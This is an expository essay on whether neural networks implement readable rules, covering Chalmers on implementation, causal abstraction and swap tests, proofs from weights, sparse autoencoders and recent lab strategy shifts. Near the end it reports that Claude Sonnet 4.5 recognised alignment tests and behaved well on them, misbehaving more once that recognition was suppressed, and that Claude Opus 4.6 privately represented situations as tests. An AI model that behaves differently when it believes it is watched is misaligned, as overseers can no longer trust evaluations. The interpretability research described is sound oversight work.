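Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains the argument using an automaton that has no input and alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock for seven minutes. Outside influences keep changing it slightly, so it is never in the same physical state twice, and we can label its states in the successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. If we define A as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. Other definitions would match the rock to any other automaton without input.

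John Searle made a similar claim about a wall in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He argued that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall is running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replied that these labels record only what happened, whereas an automaton's table also covers what would have happened. If the table has a step from A to B, the object must move to B however it came to be in A. The object must also be such that it would have followed the steps that never came up. The rock meets neither requirement, since a slight draught in the third minute could have put it into a state that has no label.

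Chalmers went on to show that this reply is not quite enough. If a system records all its inputs, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and we can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs 0, and another that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add an input record and a dial with enough settings to the first machine, it satisfies all the counterfactuals and so counts as implementing the second, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

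To exclude such cases, Chalmers required the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate region of the system. Every combination of component values must lead to the right next values. Fake implementations are still possible in principle, but one with three components would have to triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers admitted that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer can move its data around in memory. It is also too strict for neural networks that spread each piece of information over many units.

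Searle accepted that a causal definition might rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but his deeper objection was that physical states count as symbols only under someone's interpretation. Chalmers answered that we choose which automaton to ask about, but whether the system implements it is objective. This seems right for trained networks, provided that we also limit how freely their states may be grouped. Too much freedom in grouping states was the difficulty with extracting automata from recurrent networks.

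### Swapping values between inputs

The theory of causal abstraction turns Chalmers's demand into an experiment, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes explicit. We match each variable in the rule to a part of the network. Then we change a variable in the rule, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether their outputs still match.

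*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The proposed rule is to add *x* and *y* first, then add *z*. If the network follows this rule, some part of it, *L*, should hold *x* + *y*. To test this, we run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activity in *L*. We then run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activity in *L* with what we saved. According to the rule, the partial sum is now 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

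An output of 12 would show that *L* affects the answer, but not that *L* holds *x* + *y*. The table shows what the network would output if *L* held something else, and what would happen if the saved activity came from 4, 6, 9 instead.

| What *L* holds | Output after swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after swap from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 9 | 9 |
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
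| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 19 |

Only the second swap distinguishes between the three partial sums. A full test would use every pair of inputs, which for three digits means 1,000 × 1,000 pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the rule predicts. This measure extends fidelity from ordinary inputs to altered internal states.

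A swap test gives stronger evidence than probing a network's activity for information, because the test fails if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it.

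The test can also distinguish between real networks. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks that judged how sentences containing words such as "every" and "no" relate logically. One, based on the language model BERT, was 88% accurate and partly matched a rule that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other, a recurrent network with 46% accuracy, showed no such match.

### When no single unit holds the variable

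A network may store a variable across several units. Suppose one unit holds *p* + *q* and another holds *p* − *q*. Neither unit holds *p* alone, so swapping either one changes both variables. But half their sum is *p* and half their difference is *q*, so we can convert the units' activity into *p* and *q*, swap *p*, and convert back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this a distributed interchange intervention. In practice, a computer searches for a rotation of a layer's activity that makes the swaps have the effects the rule predicts.

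In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. At each of its 12 layers, they looked for each separate number, each sum of two numbers and the full sum. Through layer 4 they could find the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the full sum. In between, the sums of two numbers passed only some of the swaps, and *x* + *y* passed the most.

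So the obvious rule, "add two, then add the third", is only partly true of this model. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs. They proposed combining several rules, applying each to the inputs it fits and leaving the remaining inputs unexplained. If we require higher accuracy on the swaps, the combined rule covers fewer inputs.

The full sum passed the test at every layer, even the early ones where the model had apparently not added anything yet. Its rule goes from the inputs to the answer in one step, so passing only requires that some part of the layer carry everything relevant to the output. A perfect score is therefore little evidence that a network uses a rule if the rule has no intermediate steps.

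### Too many explanations

More detailed rules can also pass too easily. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search thoroughly for explanations.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logic gates that fit the units' activity. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

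They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of units that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements that passed every swap test, including at least one for each formula. McCulloch and Pitts had noted that behaviour does not determine the net. In this case, the tests don't determine which formula the net uses, even though the net is fully known.

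Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the swap tests. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

These counts are high partly because the task was so small. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so many different steps are hard to tell apart. When they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. The circuit test is also weak evidence about what a network does, because a part that can compute the function alone may do something else when the other units are present.

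The problem extends beyond XOR. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control the network, but they consider the current tests insufficient for finding out which rule it uses.

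### Alignments that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. The rotation in a distributed swap is one kind of alignment, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. They asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function. Their answer is that any rule for a task then matches any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

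- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the rule's steps in the right order.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why. If every input puts a layer in a different state, a complicated enough function can identify the input from that state, calculate every variable in the rule, and put each one in its own slot. After a swap, the function converts the slots back into a state that makes the network give the answer the rule predicts. The alignment has then done the calculation, while the network has only kept a record of the input, as Chalmers's machine does, and supplied a way to produce each answer.

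Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can often find such alignments, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The rule's one intermediate variable is whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. When they used a neural network as the alignment, the rule passed 100% of the swap tests on untrained language models with random weights. They could also match the rule to small trained models that had not learned the task.

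They ran a similar test on small networks that judged whether two pairs of items show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. When the alignment was a rotation, a rule that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. With a more powerful alignment, the difference between layers disappeared. On untrained networks, the most powerful alignment passed more than 80% of the swaps.

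A search can fail to find an alignment from a limited number of examples, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists. One rule for the pairs of items, which copies the first item before working out the answer, stayed at about 50% even with the powerful alignment.

### Limiting the alignment

The obvious reply is to allow only simple alignments, such as rotations, which can rearrange what a layer contains but can't do much calculation of their own. In the experiment with names, rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's accuracy.

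This restriction assumes that a rotation can separate the variables a network stores. In many networks it can, but Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a form that no rotation can separate. A test limited to rotations would miss a rule that such a network uses. If we allow more complicated alignments, we risk finding rules that the network doesn't use, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complicated the alignments should be. At the least, anyone who reports a match should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the rule fits that copy equally well, the match is not evidence that the network learned the rule.

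Geiger and colleagues (2025) show how an alignment can include a step that the network doesn't perform. Suppose a network has to determine whether two pairs of items show the same relation. One part computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part compares the second pair on its own. But we can deduce whether the second pair matches if we know the final answer and whether the first pair matches, so an alignment can treat this deduction as a variable in the network. To change the variable for the first pair, however, we would have to rewire the part that gives the final answer, not just replace that part's value.

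Geiger and colleagues accept this as an implementation of the two-step rule, because the rule correctly predicts the result of every permitted change. But they don't think every implementation is a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do in new cases. A child who uses a general rule to compare two faces and then two shapes should also be able to compare two arrows. An alignment fitted only to faces and shapes doesn't let us predict what the network will do with arrows.

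Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this reply. An alignment they fitted with one set of names failed when they tested it with another. New inputs can therefore expose at least some of the matches that depend on a powerful alignment.

An explanation can also be tested without a fitted alignment. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to closely predict the network's activity at each layer. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they replaced units' activity with formulas. An explanation is much less likely to pass such a test by accident, but it must be detailed enough to predict numbers.

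### Testing a simplified model on new inputs

Testing on new inputs is also important when the explanation is a simplified version of the network itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks including balanced brackets of several types. They then simplified the transformers' internal activity, either by keeping only the few directions in which it varied most or by replacing similar states with a single typical one. Researchers often use such simplifications to see what a network is doing.

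The simplified versions closely matched the original transformers on inputs like those in training. They matched less well on inputs that differed systematically from the training data, including some that the originals still handled correctly. Anyone who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated what the transformers had learned.

Removing a direction that hardly varies on familiar inputs has almost no effect on how the network handles them, but the same direction may determine the answer on a more deeply nested string. The M-of-N algorithm carries a similar risk because it drops small weights.

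### Turning an explanation into a proof

Unlike a test on new inputs, a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. They used explanations of these transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

If the lists have four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. We could also prove the transformer's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This proof would require no understanding of how the transformer works, but it would be very long.

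An explanation can make the proof shorter. Suppose we think the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible largest number, we can calculate from the weights the least attention it could receive, whatever the other three numbers are, and the most that those numbers could contribute to a wrong answer. If the transformer would still output the largest number in this worst case, we have proved that it is right about every list with that maximum, without running it on any of them.

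The shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee because it has to assume that the largest number gets the least attention in the same list where the other numbers distort the output most. These may be different lists, so the proof may fail to cover lists that the transformer gets right. Treating more cases separately can recover some of them, but it makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and for a given length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

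This makes the bound a useful test of an explanation. The proof works directly from the weights, so a fitted alignment can't do the calculation for the network, and a false claim about the mechanism won't lead to a strong bound. A weak bound is harder to interpret, because a correct explanation can also produce one. Real weights contain many small, patternless irregularities. Each may be harmless, but a short proof has to allow for the worst combination of them, and these allowances accumulate from one step to the next.

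### A dispute about permutations

Researchers have used this kind of proof to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks learned to combine permutations, or ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. Combining permutations, like modular addition, is what mathematicians call a group operation.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. To score a possible answer, the network in effect applies the two permutations, undoes that answer, and measures how close the result is to changing nothing. This extends the rotation account of modular addition, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

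Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but argued instead that units respond to sets of permutations called cosets. One such set contains the 24 permutations that move object 2 to place 4. If the first permutation does this and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, the combination must move object 2 to place 1. Enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer.

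A simplified version shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose the matrix method scores each candidate by undoing it and counting how many of the five objects return to where they started. The right answer scores 5, and any other scores at most 3, because one object cannot be out of place on its own. Suppose the coset method instead counts how many objects the candidate sends to the correct place. Those are the same objects, so the two methods give every candidate the same score. Even a perfect fit to the network's output scores could not distinguish the two methods.

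In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found further structure in the weights and used it to give a more complete explanation that draws on both earlier ones. They turned this explanation into a proof. For networks trained on the permutations of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking it was about three times as fast as trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

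This is good evidence that the earlier accounts left out something important, but it doesn't show that either was simply wrong. Wu and colleagues built the proofs for those accounts as well as for their own, and someone else might find a better way to use the earlier ideas. For the other 55% of the networks, the proof guaranteed less than 95%, and we can't tell from the bound alone whether those networks work differently or the proof allowed too much for their irregularities.

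## Is the obstacle in the extraction methods or in the networks?

After most failed extractions, we can't tell whether the network is irregular or the explanation is too crude. We couldn't tell for a permutation network when the proof gave only a weak guarantee. The M-of-N search failed on the third layer of the digit network, and nobody knows whether it missed a better description. In one exception, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules for a task that four rules describe, so the method was clearly at fault.

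What a large network learns may have no short description, or it may have one that we miss because we write our rules in the wrong vocabulary. These explanations predict different results, because better terms should give us a short description only in the second case.

### Knowledge that has to be listed

The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network can fit in fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that people understand the code far better than the weights, and that this may never change. Its central idea is compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. Any short list of rules for playing Go well leaves out many others that still matter,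 and instructional books have had little success in distilling the game.

The argument depends on where the knowledge comes from, not on the number of possible games, since tic-tac-toe has many games and few rules. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system has to store each one. People know about tens of thousands of kinds of object, and a network with the same knowledge would have to store a similar amount.

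A count shows why such knowledge is hard to summarise. Suppose a network has memorised a random yes-or-no label for each of *N* pictures. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign the labels, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than *N* − 10 bits. Fewer than one set of labels in a thousand therefore has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. This is true for any vocabulary we choose before seeing the labels.

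Real labels aren't random, so we can't conclude anything about a real network from the count until we know how much of its knowledge is like the facts about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording offer their answer as a conjecture. As evidence, they report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Even the compressed networks were unreadable. These results depend on the compression methods available in 2019 as well as on the networks.

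The argument also sets a high standard for success. Lillicrap and Kording want a description from which a programmer could write a good Go player without training a network. Much less may be enough to understand how a network works. One sentence can explain how to use a telephone directory, even though its contents have no short description. Similarly, some attention heads follow the same short rule on any text, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it.

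*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a vision network with a strategy of this kind. Gonçalves and Welchmann had trained it to judge which objects in a scene are nearer, using a pair of images like those from a person's two eyes. To do this, the network must match the points in the two images that come from the same point in the scene. By tracing the weights, they found that it mainly used negative weights to suppress bad matches, where one would expect positive weights that detect good ones. This discovery about the network can be stated in one sentence, but nobody could rebuild the network from that sentence. Lillicrap and Kording would not be surprised by such cases. They accept that we can build good models where the relevant part of the world is simple, and give the example of the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads.

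### A terabyte and a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) applies a similar argument to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by finding out what their internal parts do. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if this were possible, we could have built a much smaller and more efficient model in the first place.

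A weights file can be far larger than the behaviour requires, which weakens this inference. Huang and colleagues pruned one transformer's program from over 16 million lines to three. The transformer only had to find the most frequent character in a string, so we shouldn't expect a similar reduction for a language model. But the example shows that we can't estimate the length of the best description from the size of the file. Even a short description might not let us build the model with less computation, since we may need to train a large network before we can find it.

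Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing when they argue that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity, they say, exists to handle cases where no simple rule works, and these are also the cases where a system is most likely to do harm. The evidence from rule extraction supports them. The M-of-N rules for DNA did not reproduce most of the networks' mistakes, and reading the examples that most strongly activate the web address feature in GPT-2 small would probably not have revealed its exception.

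They also point to the record of earlier methods, which they consider very poor. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a network's decision. A 2020 study set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to perform a particular task, but the neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

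This record is good evidence that the methods were bad, but much weaker evidence that the networks contained nothing for a better method to find. The saliency maps would have failed on a simple network too. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to call it an assumption that models reason by processes a person could grasp. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* explicitly assumes that networks contain explanations researchers can extract. The opposite view is also an assumption, at least for any network whose knowledge nobody has measured.

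Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to study the insides of models, but from the top down, as meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule. In representation engineering, the approach they prefer, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them, for example to make a model more honest. Lillicrap and Kording doubt comparisons of this kind when the aim is a working model of a brain. A temperature can summarise the atoms in a gas because they are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be different and may carry the effects of events from long ago. The same seems true of the weights of a trained network.

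### Which parts should the rules mention?

The parts that engineers built into a network may be the wrong units for rules to refer to. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, "this neuron is on" is a poor condition for a rule about cats.

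The network's categories may also differ from ours. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide instead of their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who looked for rules about fins and scales would get poor fidelity and might decide that the network had no simple rule, when the rule "if there are fingers around it, it's a fish" would do much better.

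Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to find better terms automatically, but their features only approximate a network's internal activity. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), replacing the real activity at one point in a language model with the approximation from the best SAEs of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers would require inserting several SAEs, which might make the predictions even worse.

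Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field didn't realise this, partly because almost all papers on SAEs reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, where it can look small. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE could therefore miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features and still get a good score.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the approximation error showed no signs of disappearing. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help them and others discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that mark whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. The features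 are therefore useful for exploring a model, but too inexact for rules that are supposed to hold without exception.

### Good terms with misleading links

Even a perfect list of features might not give us readable rules. A model has far more features than dimensions to store them in, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose three features share a plane, with directions 120° apart. One part of the model writes the first feature into the plane, and another part reads the second feature from it. The reader picks up

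cos 120° = −0.5

of whatever the writer put there. On paper, the first feature strongly suppresses the second, although nothing in the task connects them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference weights. These links between features are either irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harmful to it. Two features can have a strong link even if they never occur together in real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many links went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active at the same time. A rule taken from such a link would be true of the weights, but its condition would never be met in practice.

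This is a serious difficulty for reading rules directly from weights, as Friedman and colleagues did for attention heads in GPT-2 small. One remedy is to remove the links that don't help the model, which should leave a sparser network in which every link does something. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a single-layer transformer and measured how much each link changed its output and whether the change helped. The obstacle is partly in the network, because the spurious links exist there, and partly in the method, because a better method could filter them out.

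### Would logic be any clearer?

A decision tree or a set of logical formulas is only as clear as its symbols, so it can be as obscure as a network's numbers. If a box in a decision tree is labelled "high debts", we can see exactly how the tree uses it, but something has to ensure that the box really responds to high debts. A person who builds the tree by hand chooses the label and the test together, but when a learning program invents the box, nobody has matched a label to its test.

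Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules had this weakness because they reused the names of the units in the starting network. If training had changed what a unit meant, a rule containing that unit's old name would have been just as short and faithful to the network, but the name would have misled a biologist.

Labels can also become wrong in ordinary software. A variable called "total" may stop holding the total after someone edits the program, and many bugs are of this kind. So a fair comparison would be between a trained network and a logical system of similar ability. No person could write such a system by hand, so it would have to learn its own structure, and it would then have the same trouble with labels.

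The argument about labels concerns only what a system's symbols refer to, but to understand a system we also need to know how it gets from one symbol to the next. A decision tree still lets us trace a decision step by step, which is more than a network offers, and a programmer who has misnamed a variable can usually find and correct the mistake. I think this answers the argument for small systems. With a tree large enough to imitate a language model, we could trace any answer after the fact, but we would probably still have to run the tree to find out how it would answer a new question.

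### Were the neurons readable all along?

In the autumn of 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an image network that had helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced for reasons unrelated to interpretability, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

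Language models also now look more readable. An automated study in 2023 found that about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, have one main job, counting the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately. Some neurons that seemed to mix jobs turned out to have developed in stages. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

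Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main feed-forward layers on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

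These results are much better than those for the attention rules in GPT-2 small, but they share some weaknesses. The 95% comes from comparing passages that activate a neuron with random text, which contains few near misses. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. When Tigges and colleagues replaced neurons' strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, they reversed 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss also applies to the 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings carry over to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public.

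If Goodfire is right, a good part of the vocabulary problem came from poor tools and faults in early architectures, but Lillicrap and Kording's objection would still stand. Cammarata trained versions of the image network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. The terms stay clear as the network grows, but their number increases, so a dictionary of a large network would be good but very long. The rules for how all those neurons combine would be longer still.

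### Networks that are formulas

One can train a network that can only use readable terms, instead of looking for better terms after training. Decision trees are an old example, and Sharkey and colleagues list several newer designs. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) describes networks whose units compute the connectives of a logic developed by Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true).

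Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then limits the total to between 0 and 1. Wurm used this function to turn formulas into networks. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the bias has the right value, the unit computes a logical connective. The table shows four units with inputs *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.7.

| Weight of *x* | Weight of *y* | Bias | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
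| 1 | 1 | −1 | *x* and *y* | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *x* or *y* | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | not *x*, and *y* | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | if *x* then *y* | 0.9 |

In McCulloch and Pitts's nets, the exact match between units and logic depended on all-or-none firing. Here the match is still exact even though activity is graded, because the logic is graded too. A decompositional method can therefore extract rules from such a network one unit at a time without the rounding errors that affected the M-of-N algorithm.

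Some units still don't fit, such as one with three inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1. On yes-or-no inputs, it comes on when at least two of the three are on, which is neither "and" nor "or". Leandro's method tries to split it into two two-input units whose biases add up to the original bias. This gives "(*x* or *y*) and *z*" or "(*x* and *y*) or *z*", possibly with the inputs reordered, and each formula is wrong in one of the eight cases. An exact formula exists, and it is very short as an M-of-N rule, but this step can't find it.

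The hard part is getting whole-number weights from training, which changes weights by small amounts. Leandro calls this crystallization and compares three methods on six small standard datasets. The most reliable one uses rounded weights to calculate the network's answers while it adjusts an unrounded copy. It produced whole-number weights every time and had the best accuracy overall. A corrected version of a second-order method from the original 2009 work was very fast on simple logical problems but could not guarantee whole numbers. The third method always produced them but failed on datasets with many informative inputs.

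On MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying imaginary robots, one network became the formula

¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour),

where ⊕ is the graded "or". It is right 97.2% of the time. Leandro says that it captures the true rule, but at 97.2% it can't be the complete rule unless some of the test answers are wrong. The formula also shows why labels matter. A body shape isn't true or false, so a reader has to find out which shape and which colour the inputs count as 1 before the formula means anything.

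Leandro also extends the networks to more layers, using shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Whatever the layer has learned, the unit that combines the two can only compute "and" or "or", unless its output is constant. But this guarantee covers only that unit. If the formula is "*F* and *h*", and *F* stands for a layer whose weights don't match any connective, we can read the formula's outer structure but not *F*.

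Such networks show that training can produce readable rules for tasks that have short ones and whose inputs already have names, but recognising a pedestrian may not have a short rule. Larger readable designs must also be cheap enough to compete with ordinary networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues saw some progress with models designed for interpretability, but no signs that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

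### The laboratories change their aims

That judgement was part of a wider change of direction at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose a practical safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress by whether the method solves the problem. They said they were disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, both their own and others'.

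One obstacle they name is self-repair. Removing part of a network may cause other parts to compensate, so the output changes less than it otherwise would and the experiment understates what the removed part does. This would affect any experiment that tests an extracted rule by removing parts. They do not rule out that complete reverse engineering could succeed with more time, but they call it one bet among several.

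In their main example, partial understanding was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple method, and the researchers did not need to know what rule the model used to identify tests.

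Anthropic's own team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in real use.

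One tool for such work uses ordinary English instead of rules. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another copy to reconstruct the state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly ensure that the descriptions are true. Each description also applies to only one moment, so it can show an investigator what information the model had when it acted, but not what the model would do the next time the same information came up.

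The two laboratories' decisions are weak evidence about whether large networks have readable rules, because both teams were choosing how to spend their time and cared a lot about how soon the work would be useful. Goodfire looked at the same kind of network in the same autumn as Lindsey's update and became more optimistic about studying its mechanisms directly.
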